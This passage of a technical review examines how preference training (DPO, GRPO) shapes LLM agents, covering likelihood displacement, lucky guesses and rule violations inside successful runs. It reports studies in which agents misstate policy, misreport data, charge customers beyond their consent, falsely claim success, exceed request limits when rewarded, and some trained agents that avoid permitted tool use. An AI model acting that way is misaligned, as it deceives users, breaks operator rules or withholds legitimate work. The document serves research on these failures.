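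One simple experiment trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The cause is how a language model scores words: it takes the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, with a vector for each candidate word. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, and the word vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 2) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels the features they share and leaves (0, 1), which happens to favor "Yes". A small move in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" and raises the score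 of "Yes" by twice as much. "No" then loses probability if "Yes" started with more than half the probability of "Never".

For longer texts, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with what they call the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k \mathbf{h}^w_k,\ \sum_k \mathbf{h}^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k \mathbf{h}^w_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^w_k$ and $\mathbf{h}^l_k$ are the model's hidden vectors just before token $k$ of the chosen and rejected text. Models were trained on groups of 512 chat pairs with different scores. Low-scoring pairs raised the probability of the chosen responses, while high-scoring pairs lowered it, with larger drops at higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict displacement.

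The effect can make training produce the opposite of its intended result. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Pairing two runs by the same agent on the same task may pose a similar risk, since the runs often share commands, formats and much of their reasoning.

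*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen responses also become much less likely on test prompts. Razin and colleagues think this displacement is often benign in general chat, where many answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct. Agent tasks seem closer to mathematics in this respect, because a slightly wrong command can make the whole task fail.

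The most direct measurements on agents come from online reinforcement learning. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train agents that answer questions with a search engine. They counted the first search of a failed run as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a search in a successful run. The share of failed runs with a correct first search rose to about 60% by training step 140. Meanwhile, the probability of the model's first action fell faster than that of its second, and eventually the model wrote nonsense.

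Successful runs also became less likely between training steps 60 and 120, even though the average reward was still rising, and their likelihood dropped sharply after step 120. To isolate the effect of a single update, Deng and colleagues sampled eight runs per question, kept the questions with both successes and failures, and applied one GRPO update per question, resetting the model each time. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the successful runs less likely on more than half of the questions.

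In theory, GRPO has no net effect on the likelihood of a search that is equally common in successes and failures. Deng and colleagues show how failed runs can still harm training. They do the most damage when the model assigns them low probability, which makes their gradients large, and when their hidden vectors resemble those of successful runs. As likelihoods fall, the next updates become more harmful.

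The proposed remedy is a penalty that applies when an action in a successful run becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. Without it, training of a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 200. With enough weight on the penalty, training continued past step 500. A 7-billion-parameter base model trained with the penalty averaged 48.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for GRPO's best checkpoint before collapse. The agents still learned from outcome labels alone, so much of the damage came from the update rule rather than a lack of step labels.

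### Adding imitation to the loss

IPR includes an SFT term to guard against displacement by directly raising the probability of the chosen run. Xiong and colleagues added it because DPO controls only relative probabilities, and an agent usually has far more wrong actions than correct ones to choose from. They then removed parts of the loss one at a time. The table gives the average reward out of 100, including for InterCodeSQL, where an agent queries a database and the grader compares its results with the correct ones.

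| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| Full IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without the SFT term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |
| Without whole-run pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Without step-level pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |

Removing the SFT term did the most harm in every environment. On InterCodeSQL, the agent scored 23 points below the imitation-only model, which is strong evidence that preference training can destroy skills the agent already had. The drop may have been largest there because the agent writes its own database queries, so probability removed from one query can shift to countless wrong ones. WebShop and ALFWorld have only 8 and 13 kinds of action.

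The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of whole-run pairs, since the version without the SFT term still trained on step-level pairs. Xiong and colleagues also used learning rates 10 to 50 times ETO's. ETO improved on imitation in its first round without an SFT term, so the need for one seems to depend on how strongly training changes the model.

The SFT term is also much stronger than it looks. In IPR's formula, it gives every chosen step a gradient weight of 1, while the weight from the whole-run DPO loss starts at 0.05 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and shrinks from there. Much of the training is therefore continued imitation, which leaves the agent with a working method, though not necessarily its own. It doesn't restore a correct step that appears only in failed runs. In the sales example, the SFT term would make printing the first rows more likely but would not remove the penalty on loading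 the file.

*MiroThinker* also adds an SFT loss on the preferred runs to stabilize training, but this doesn't always stabilize it. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) included such a loss when pairing edited runs with the raw versions that led to the same answer. One type of edit still pushed the SFT model so far from its usual behavior that training diverged. Accuracy held up better when DPO started from a model that had already learned to imitate the edited runs.

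*SLIME* (2026) protects the rejected text more directly, by adding a loss penalty when the model gives any token in it an extremely low probability, on the grounds that such text is often partly correct. In a refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, an SFT term prevented the decline, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more than the SFT term did.

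### Expert runs against the agent's own

Razin and colleagues recommend pairs whose responses are clearly different. Expert runs paired with agent failures usually are, but the clearest difference may be who wrote them. *More is Less* (2025) examined this problem in safety training. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, a linear classifier could easily tell them apart, and the models seemed to learn superficial patterns instead of safety. Chosen and rejected responses were harder to tell apart when the model had written both.

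*Deep-Reporter* (2026) shows how easily an agent can reach a low DPO loss on such pairs. Its developers paired about 8,000 human-curated runs with runs by the model, treated as the lower-quality side. The loss ended at 0.024. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, a pair with that loss has a gap of about 37 between its two log-probability ratios. The training sequences averaged almost 7,000 tokens, so a shift of less than 0.01 per token would be enough, and a slight preference for the curators' phrasing could cause it. At that gap, the weight on every step would have fallen to about 5% of its starting value.

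Pairing an agent's own runs avoids this shortcut. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for a research agent already trained with SFT. A judge model scores several runs per task, and the developers pair the two best with the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs.

Experiments that vary who wrote each side of the pair seem to favor experts. In ETO's WebShop test without expert runs, training the agent only on its own pairs made it worse. Li and colleagues tested CSO on GAIA with three sources of pairs. It scored 49.5% with expert successes and agent failures, 46.6% with expert successes and expert failures, and 42.7% with agent successes and agent failures.

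These results don't show that expert runs are better for trajectory-level DPO. The WebShop agent had no prior training on the task, so its chosen runs were often just less bad than the rejected ones, and there was little good behavior to which training could shift probability. The same kind of pairs helped once the model had learned from its own successes. In the CSO experiment, training on any of the three kinds of pairs also beat the 35.9% from imitation alone.

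More importantly, CSO's pairs contain single steps, not whole runs. Both sides share a history, and the agent itself has completed the task after the expert's step. The expert's style can therefore affect only one step, and the correct steps before it receive no penalty. The 6.8-point advantage over agent-only pairs is seven questions out of 103. It suggests that experts are a good source of better actions, but it is little evidence about the effect of pairing their entire runs with an agent's failures.

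### Masking the shared opening

A developer can also protect early steps by giving both runs the same opening. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the agent review its own attempt, identify the turn where it went wrong and retry from there with written guidance. They remove the guidance from the training text, so the model has to learn the correction itself. They also mask the shared opening, so only the steps from the chosen turn onward contribute to the update.

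In plain DPO, an opening shared by both trajectories already cancels out of the loss, so masking it changes nothing unless the loss also has an SFT term. Shi and colleagues use a method similar to GRPO, so if the original run and the retry both score below the group's average, training lowers the probability of their shared opening twice.

In their ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the mask helped slightly. Without it, average reward fell from 92.8 to 91.4 out of 100 in ALFWorld and from 66.3 to 64.9 in WebShop. Removing instead the extra weight they give to successful runs lowered the rewards more, to 88.1 and 64.6. This fits the IPR result, where strengthening the chosen side also mattered a great deal. Shi and colleagues argue that when failures dominate, suppressing them shifts probability to arbitrary text unless successes absorb it.

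The mask depends on correctly identifying the turn where the mistake occurred. If the review places the mistake too late, the real error remains in the shared opening and gets no penalty. If it places the mistake too early, correct steps in the failed run still lose probability.

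## Lucky guesses and rule violations in successful trajectories

Trajectory-level DPO also rewards bad steps when they occur in a run that succeeds. An agent that answers questions about company accounts might guess a figure without searching and happen to be right. A customer-service agent might skip the identity check that company policy requires and refund a customer who turns out to be genuine. Both runs get a success label, so either can become the chosen member of a pair.

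Most guesses fail, so other runs provide evidence against guessing. But if the identity check never affects the result, no number of outcome-labeled runs will provide evidence against skipping it.

### How sampling exposes a guess

Suppose an agent guesses in half of 1,000 runs and works carefully in the rest. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time and careful work 80%, so 125 guessing runs and 400 careful runs succeed. Guessing runs therefore make up 24% of the successes (125 of 525) and 79% of the failures (375 of 475).

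If the developer pairs successes with failures at random, a guess is preferred to careful work in about 5% of pairs (0.24 × 0.21), and careful work is preferred to a guess in about 60% (0.76 × 0.79). In the remaining 35%, both runs guess or neither does. Over 100 pairs, careful work is preferred in about 55 more pairs than guessing is, with a standard deviation of about 6. This agrees with the expected-gradient result, because guessing succeeds less often than the agent's overall rate of 52.5%.

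The picture changes when answers are easier to guess. The table keeps careful work at 80% and varies the success rate of guessing.

| Guesses that succeed | Chosen runs with a guess | Rejected runs with a guess | Guess beats careful work | Careful work beats guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 79% | 5% | 60% |
| 50% | 38% | 71% | 11% | 44% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 53% | 33% | 35% | 16% |

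Yes-or-no questions could produce the case in the second row. If nine answers in ten are "no", an agent that always guesses "no" falls in the last row. More data then only strengthens the preference for guessing, so the lucky guess is a case of label blindness rather than noise.

Having only one pair per task also weakens the correction. In 5% of tasks, that pair favors a guess over careful work, and in another 19% it favors one guess over another. In 60% of tasks, the pair favors careful work over a guess, but these pairs can correct the others only if the network generalizes from skipping the search on one question to skipping it on another.

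Sampling more runs of the same question has limited benefit because the correct answer is the same in every run. If "Lisbon" is correct, every run that answers "Lisbon" without searching succeeds. Training then lowers the probability of skipping the search, but raises the probability of "Lisbon" in runs that skip it. If the agent memorizes the answer before it stops guessing, guessing always works on that question, though it can still fail on new ones.

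ETO avoids rewarding many lucky guesses, because a lucky success usually ties with the expert's run and drops out of the data.

### Luck in random environments

Sometimes a trajectory succeeds because of chance in the environment. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies agents that learn by imitation which actions tend to accompany a given reward, and are then asked to achieve a high one. In its gambling example, three actions appear equally often in the data. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time, but its losses are large enough to bring its average to −2.5. The third also loses on average and never gives exactly 1.

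Among the runs that earned 1, a third took the gamble that averages −2.5. An agent that imitates those runs therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the safe action guarantees 1. More data from the same source doesn't help because the proportions stay the same. Paster and colleagues propose grouping runs so that a run's group is independent of luck, then using each group's average return as the target. This method scored 1.0 on the gambling task, compared with −0.02 for imitation based on each run's own return.

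Paster and colleagues attribute the failure to training only on winning runs, which leaves out the runs where the same gamble lost. DPO includes those losses as rejected runs. If the only actions are the safe one and the gamble that averages −2.5, and success means earning 1, the gamble appears in a third of chosen runs and all rejected ones, so DPO discourages it.

The result therefore applies to imitating successes, including the SFT term that developers often add to DPO, but not to the comparison between successes and failures. In the guessing example, imitating the successes would reduce guessing from 50% to 24%. Repeating this with fresh runs from the updated agent would reduce it to about 9%, but further training on the original successes would leave it at 24%.

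DPO has a related problem when rewards are graded, because it uses only which trajectory scored higher, not the size of the difference. Suppose a cautious purchase always scores 0.6, while a risky one scores 0.7 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. The risky purchase averages only 0.42, but it wins 60% of comparisons with the cautious one, so DPO favors it. Success-or-failure labels avoid this problem because the action that wins more comparisons also succeeds more often.

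### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of flawed successes in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems and asked people to check the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. One method sampled 96 solutions per problem and trained the model to imitate those with the right answer. Even when a reward model then selected the best of 96 solutions to each test problem, 12.4% of the solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step.

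The error rate was 3.8% for a method that used human judgments of individual steps and 5.5% for one that trained against a reward model that had learned only from final answers. These comparisons are rough because raters checked only about 200 solutions per model, and the 12.4% rate would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough. The starting point also mattered. The 12.4% model began with only a few example solutions in its prompt, but when Uesato and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on human-written solutions, training on final answers gave an error rate of 3.7%.

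More recent theory is more favorable to outcome labels. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, analyze GRPO when only the final answer earns a reward. Let correct reasoning reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with probability $\beta$, and let $p_c$ be the share of solutions with correct reasoning. For large groups of samples, the average credit approaches

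$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{for correct reasoning and}\quad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{for flawed reasoning,}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. In the guessing example, careful work gets about +0.55 and guessing −0.55. GRPO therefore favors correct reasoning whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the same condition that separates the rows of the table above.

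Wen and colleagues also compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after such training, and used a smaller model to judge the reasoning. The trained model was more likely to produce at least one solution with both sound reasoning and the right answer, for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

The theorem averages over all flawed reasoning, which can hide differences between flawed methods. If the overall success rate is 52.5%, a flawed method that works 70% of the time still gets positive credit. Its credit turns negative only after the overall rate passes 70%, and a flawed method that always works never gets negative credit.

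### Violations that don't change the result

Suppose the agent skips a required identity check in half of its runs, and the check has no effect on success. Half of the chosen runs and half of the rejected runs then lack the check. In 25% of random pairs, only the rejected run includes the check, and in another 25%, only the chosen run does. Over 100 pairs, the expected difference between these two counts is zero, with a standard deviation of about 7. More data brings the average training signal for or against the check closer to zero, but training should favor a step that policy requires.

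A particular set of pairs can still make the agent skip the check more or less often by chance, and later outcomes won't correct the change. The way the pairs are built can also change how often the agent skips it. If the chosen runs come from a stronger model that skips the check more often than the agent's failed runs do, training makes the violation more common. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) similarly argues that imitation trains software agents on every step of a run, including hallucinated reasoning, even when the final patch passes its tests.

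Required checks also tend to make success less likely, because the customer may give up or the agent may run out of turns. If performing the check lowers the success rate from 80% to 76%, the outcome label favors skipping it.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often successful agents break rules or mislead users. Their framework, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, compares what an agent read, what it told the user and what it did. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task in τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer.

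GPT-5 then judged every transcript, with access to the company policy and the expected result. A success counted as clean only if it passed six tests:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It did what it claimed to have done.
- It reported data from its tools accurately.
- It respected the user's stated wishes.
- It answered the user's questions.

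The framework scores needless tool calls separately, so a success that includes them can still count as clean if the agent acted honestly. Cao and colleagues call successes that aren't clean "corrupt successes" and found them in every model they tested.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Clean success rate | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
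| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral ranks above Kimi by ordinary success but below it by clean success. In every domain, each model achieved clean success in all four attempts on at most 24% of tasks.

All of these runs received full reward, though their violations differ in severity. One Kimi run told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m., then switched the payment method without asking. A Mistral run obtained consent for a 69-dollar upgrade and charged 209 dollars. Other runs stated policy incompletely or transferred the customer to a human agent unnecessarily. GPT-5's most common violation was breaking policy, Kimi's was misstating it, and Mistral's was misreporting data.

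Cao and colleagues compared the judge's findings for two types of error, involving unneeded or forbidden actions, with the list of expected actions, which supported about 90% of them. A manual check of 150 other findings confirmed 89%. They also read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. These checks show that few of the flags were false alarms, but they don't measure how many violations the judge missed.

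The manual review also found faults in τ-bench. In one airline task, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket that policy didn't allow the agent to cancel or change. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking. The customer accepted, but the same message contained the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking. The database stayed unchanged and the run got full reward. If GPT-5 had made this permitted booking, it would have scored zero, because the grader treated any change to the database as a failure.

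On the same task, Mistral promised to make the forbidden cancellation, but the conversation ended before it could do so. This run also got full reward. A largely proper refusal and a promise to break policy therefore got the same label, and both runs succeeded because of when the conversation ended.

Estimates from other work depend heavily on which rules the researchers check. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) automatically checked 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found a procedural violation in 48 (83%). Some violations were small, such as doing arithmetic without the required calculator tool. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, applied a narrower set of coded rules to other models on the airline tasks. Only 10 of 189 successes broke a rule, but 17 of 98 did in runs by a different model.

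Agents also make the opposite error of claiming success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found such claims in nearly half of failed airline and retail runs on τ²-bench. A database check puts these runs on the rejected side of a pair, but a judge model may not. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts, including one that contained the task specification. None scored above 0.65 at separating false claims from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence. Developers who use judge models to label outcomes could therefore miss violations and also reward false claims of success.

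### Whether training spreads violations

Cao and colleagues counted violations in existing models and didn't train any agents, so their results don't show whether training on corrupt successes makes violations more common. The closest experiment with DPO, by Yu, used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which emails, web pages and other tool results contain malicious instructions. A program checked each tool call against written rules, such as sending money only to recipients the user named or had dealt with before.

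Yu collected 2,351 runs from an 8-billion-parameter model. Of the 570 successes, 71 contained a call that the program rejected, although in 26 of these the user had requested the rejected action. The table shows how often the agent broke the rules on new tasks after each kind of training. Each DPO version started from the model trained to imitate only compliant successes.

| Training | Runs with a violation |
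|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Imitate all successes | 30.8% |
| Imitate compliant successes only | 28.8% |
| DPO against failures without violations | 31.9% |
| DPO against any failures | 20.2% |
| DPO against runs with violations | 10.3% |

Imitating all successes, including the flawed ones, reduced violations. Removing the flawed successes made little further difference, and the 2-point gap is no larger than the variation between training runs. In this benchmark, following a malicious instruction often prevents the agent from finishing the user's task, so successes contain fewer violations than failures.

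The DPO results fit the same explanation. When the rejected runs were ordinary failures, 55% of them contained a violation, and training reduced violations substantially. When Yu removed violations from the rejected side, DPO didn't reduce them. But every DPO version used the same compliant chosen runs, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of violations in chosen runs.

Some of the improvement came from agents avoiding tools. In one training run of the version with the fewest violations, permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 test runs, and success on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, DPO training against rule-breaking runs produced an agent that made no database changes in 60 conversations.

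In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested rules that had no effect on success, such as checking a precondition before acting. They used GRPO instead of DPO. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every run. Penalizing each violation, giving credit for following the rule, and adding a few compliant demonstrations brought violations close to zero while success remained high.

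In a benchmark of command-line tasks, the penalized agent averaged 0.66 harmful actions per run, compared with 3.71 for the outcome-only agent. Both had similar, very low success rates. Because these comparisons are between trained agents, they show that outcome training fails to remove the violations, but not that it causes them. Li and Shi also found that a penalty without any reward for success reduced task success to zero, because the easiest way to avoid violations is to do nothing.

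In Elkoussy and Perez's *AgentLTL* (2026), training that directly rewarded rule-following, correct answers and similarity to a reference run raised average compliance from 0.511 to 0.770 and the rate of correct answers from 0.296 to 0.728.

The clearest evidence that training can make violations more common comes from tasks where violations increase the reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model tasks that it could complete partly through requests to an external service. The instructions limited the number of requests. The agent could meet the basic goal within the limit, but it got more work done and received a higher reward if it exceeded the limit. After GRPO training on that reward alone, the share of runs that broke the limit rose from 27.1% to 75.0%.

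The agent also did more genuine work, so the problem did not show in its score. If preference pairs were ranked by that score, the run that exceeded the limit would often be chosen. With a fixed penalty for any violation, the agent exceeded the limit in only 8.3% of runs and did about as much work as the untrained model.

Rewarding violations in a minority of training tasks was enough to make them common in test runs. Exceeding the limit was forbidden but profitable in only a quarter of the training tasks. Shen found that after 128 updates, 97.9% of test runs under a limit contained a profitable violation.

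## Mistakes and recoveries in successful trajectories

Successful runs also contain ordinary mistakes that the agent later fixes. Suppose the agent that totals a shop's June sales takes these seven steps:

1. List the files.
2. Print the first rows of the sales file.
3. Keep the rows for May.
4. Print the filtered rows.
5. Go back to the full file and keep the rows for June.
6. Add up the amounts.
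7. Report the total.

The total is correct, so this run can be the chosen run in a pair. If the rejected run contains neither filter, the first DPO update gives +0.05 to both the wrong filter at step 3 and the repair at step 5. The agent becomes more likely to fix a wrong filter, which is useful, but also more likely to apply one.

In another run, the agent makes and repairs the same mistake, then miscopies the total into the report. If the developer pairs this failure with a success that never needed the repair, the repair gets −0.05, the same as the copying error. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe a real example from WebShop in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*. The task was to buy a black wall lamp for under $100. GPT-3 opened a table lamp by mistake, noticed the error and went back to search, but the run still failed. They point out that ETO would penalize the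 return to the search page too.

### Why reversible mistakes persist

Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time after filtering correctly. After a wrong filter it always fails unless it fixes the filter, and fixing it restores the 70% chance. If the agent fixes the filter with probability $\rho$, the mistake lowers its chance of success by

$$0.70\,(1-\rho).$$

The mistake lowers the agent's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.35 if the agent fixes it half the time, but only to 0.68 if it fixes it 97% of the time. The signal against making the mistake therefore weakens as the agent gets better at recovering.

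A drop of 0.02 is hard to detect from outcomes. The success rate measured over $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/n}$, which falls to 0.02 only after about 525 runs through that step. Reducing it to half the drop takes about 2,100 runs. Both figures assume that the 70% rate is already known. If it also has to be estimated from sampled runs, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.02 only after about 1,070 runs with the mistake and as many without it.

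Preference pairs have the same problem. If half the agent's runs contain this mistake and the developer pairs successes with failures at random, the run without the mistake is preferred to a run with it in about 26 of every 100 pairs, and the reverse happens in about 24. In a sample of 100 pairs, that difference of about 2 has a standard deviation of 7.

Most penalties after the mistake fall on the repair, because the agent nearly always makes it. Among failed runs that contain the wrong filter, 91% also contain the repair. When the developer pairs the agent's own runs, the repairs in successful runs offset these penalties. ETO discards most of those successes as ties, so the repair gets almost only penalties. The average update still favors repairing, because the agent fails every time it leaves the wrong filter in place and only 30% of the time after repairing it. But the agent leaves the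 filter in place so rarely that a small dataset may contain no such case, and then training only makes the repair less likely.

If the agent always repairs the mistake and has unlimited time, the label can't discourage the mistake. Wasted steps affect the outcome only if there is a step limit or an explicit penalty. For example, under a step limit, a two-step detour lowers the expected outcome by 0.02 if about 3% of the runs that would otherwise succeed have fewer than two steps to spare. A penalty of 0.01 per step would subtract the same 0.02 for the detour in every run, but it would also make total run length part of the training signal.

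### Wasted steps in passing coding runs

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined how coding agents work when they succeed. They collected 2,614 runs of the OpenHands agent with eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their method needs at least five passing runs per task, so they kept 47 tasks and 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed the tests.

A program labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, which covers bookkeeping and reasoning. The label depends on context, so reading a file usually counts as exploration, but rereading one the agent has edited counts as verification. The program then merges passing runs of the same task into a graph of known solutions, leaving out the run it is about to score. The score runs from 0 to 100, with these weights:

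- 25% for how much of the closest path in the graph the run covers
- 25% for coherence, which falls when the agent returns to an earlier stage or retries blindly
- 18% for including the same stages of work as the reference
- 12% for going through those stages in a similar order
- 10% for matching the individual steps in a similar order
- 10% for passing the tests

Passing runs with at least 70 points are "Ideal", those from 47 up to 70 are "Solid", and those below 47 are "Lucky Passes". On a separate pilot set of 278 runs, a threshold of 46.4 best separated passing from failing runs. Sahoo and colleagues rounded this up to 47, although the pilot score was weighted differently. They chose 70 as a reporting convention. Passing the tests earns 10 points, so a Lucky Pass has fewer than 37 points from everything else.

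By these cutoffs, 20.2% of the passing runs were Ideal, 69.1% were Solid and 10.7% (122 runs) were Lucky Passes. The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. "Lucky" here means the agent followed a poor process. The score doesn't measure whether the run succeeded by chance or would succeed again.

The Lucky Passes fall into five groups:

| What the agent did | Runs |
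|---|---|
| Tried repeatedly until something worked | 42 |
| Made a partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Fixed the problem quickly without checking it | 19 |
| Took a valid approach unlike the reference solutions | 15 |
| Explored far longer than necessary | 5 |

Without the 15 valid but unusual runs, the rate falls to 9.4%. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the reference graphs from different passing runs, it was 8.3%. One task produced 16 of the Lucky Passes, and at least two passing runs on it never edited the source code, which suggests that its tests can pass without a fix.

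Blind retries, in which the agent repeats similar actions instead of diagnosing a failure, wasted an average of 11.4 steps in the Lucky runs that contained them, compared with 2.7 in Ideal runs. But they were slightly less common in Lucky runs (39.3%) than in Ideal ones (44.5%). Nearly half of the Ideal runs looped back to an earlier stage, compared with 18.0% of Lucky runs. Even Ideal runs, the best tier, include many detours, partly because they tend to be longer and more thorough.

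The comparison between passing and failing runs matters more for preference training. Training pushes every step in a run equally, so both the share of runs with wasted steps and the number of wasted steps in them matter. The last two columns show that share multiplied by the average number of wasted steps in those runs.

| Type of waste | Passing runs with it | Failing runs with it | Steps wasted per passing run | Steps wasted per failing run |
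|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops back to an earlier stage | 38.7% | 39.5% | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Blind retries | 46.0% | 44.9% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Redundant steps | 50.7% | 47.6% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.1% | 9.6% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Repeated cycles of actions | 33.6% | 44.5% | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If a developer paired these runs at random, training would discourage repeated cycles but give little signal against redundant steps, and it might encourage loops back to an earlier stage. But these figures pool eight models and 47 tasks, so pairs from one agent on one task could give a different result.

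In one Lucky Pass, GPT-5.2-Codex first searched the wrong directory, then found the right file and fixed the bug with a single edit. The program counted 12 of the model's 18 steps as waste, and preference training would reinforce those 12 along with the edit.

Sahoo and colleagues had people and language models check the program's stage labels, which matched the consensus on 93.8% of steps. They didn't train any models on these runs, so their results don't show that low-scoring runs make worse training data. They suggest testing that by fine-tuning the same model on equal numbers of high-scoring and randomly selected passing runs.

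### Recovery as a skill

Discarding every run with a mistake would also discard the examples of recovery. Lan and colleagues saw the effect in the wall-lamp task. Their agent could complete the task from the beginning, but it didn't go back when they started it from the table lamp's page.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in agents that operate desktop applications. It collected 619 failures by six agents and located the first mistake in each that the agent never undid. Another run then took over between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake, without being told that anything was wrong. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any takeover point, or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks within three attempts. Kimi-K3 could solve 66.9% of the tasks in MyPCBench, a desktop benchmark, from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed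 runs.

To create training data, Hu and colleagues replayed real failures and had a 35-billion-parameter model continue from the damaged state, with hints about the error. They kept only continuations that completed the task, then removed the hints so the model had to learn to find the problem itself. They trained the model to imitate the continuations but not the mistakes.

After training on about 8,600 such recoveries, the model detected 35.2% of errors, compared with 19.9% before training and 23.6% for a control model trained only on successful runs. Recovery training also helped on tasks that started without an inherited error. On MyPCBench, the recovery-trained model solved 24.5% of tasks within three attempts, while the control solved 13.8%. Agents still make their own mistakes on these tasks, so better recovery can raise their ordinary success rate.

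### Masking the mistake and keeping the repair

Imitation learning makes it simple to teach the repair without the mistake, because each step has its own term in the loss. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to analyze remote-sensing data such as satellite images, masks mistaken steps out of the loss, as it does observations. The mistake and the resulting error message stay in the agent's input, so the agent learns how to respond to them but is not directly trained to make the mistake.

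Fu, He and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this mask in *AgentRefine*. They had GPT-4o invent tasks and write complete runs, each with at least two mistakes and corrections. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by imitation on 8,000 examples and tested it in five text environments absent from the training data. The averages below give each environment equal weight, and progress measures how many intermediate goals the agent reached.

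| Training | ALFWorld success | Average success | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes masked, repairs kept | 48.5% | 24.0% | 42.0% |
| Repairs masked too | 40.3% | 19.9% | 36.1% |
| New runs without mistakes | 49.3% | 19.4% | 35.2% |
| Nothing masked | 29.9% | 13.9% | 28.2% |

Training on the mistakes did more harm than leaving out recoveries. Masking the mistakes led to a higher success rate than training on runs without mistakes in four of the five environments, while the runs without mistakes worked slightly better in ALFWorld. Unmasked mistakes may do less harm in natural data, since GPT-4o had to put several mistakes into every run.

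Masking depends on knowing which steps are mistakes. *RS-Claw-Evolution* masks a step if it causes an explicit error, such as a program crash, or breaks a rule about format or procedure. This wouldn't catch the May filter, which runs without error. In the desktop failures that Hu and colleagues annotated, 57.3% of the original mistakes were planning or perception errors, and the median mistake took 17 steps to become visible.

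*Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) avoids having to detect mistakes by deliberately adding them to the training runs. Its agent answers questions about long videos by zooming in on segments, and the added mistakes are zooms into the wrong segment. Training masks these zooms but includes the steps where the agent zooms back out and moves to the right segment. The added mistakes are easy to label, but they may differ from the ones an agent makes by itself.

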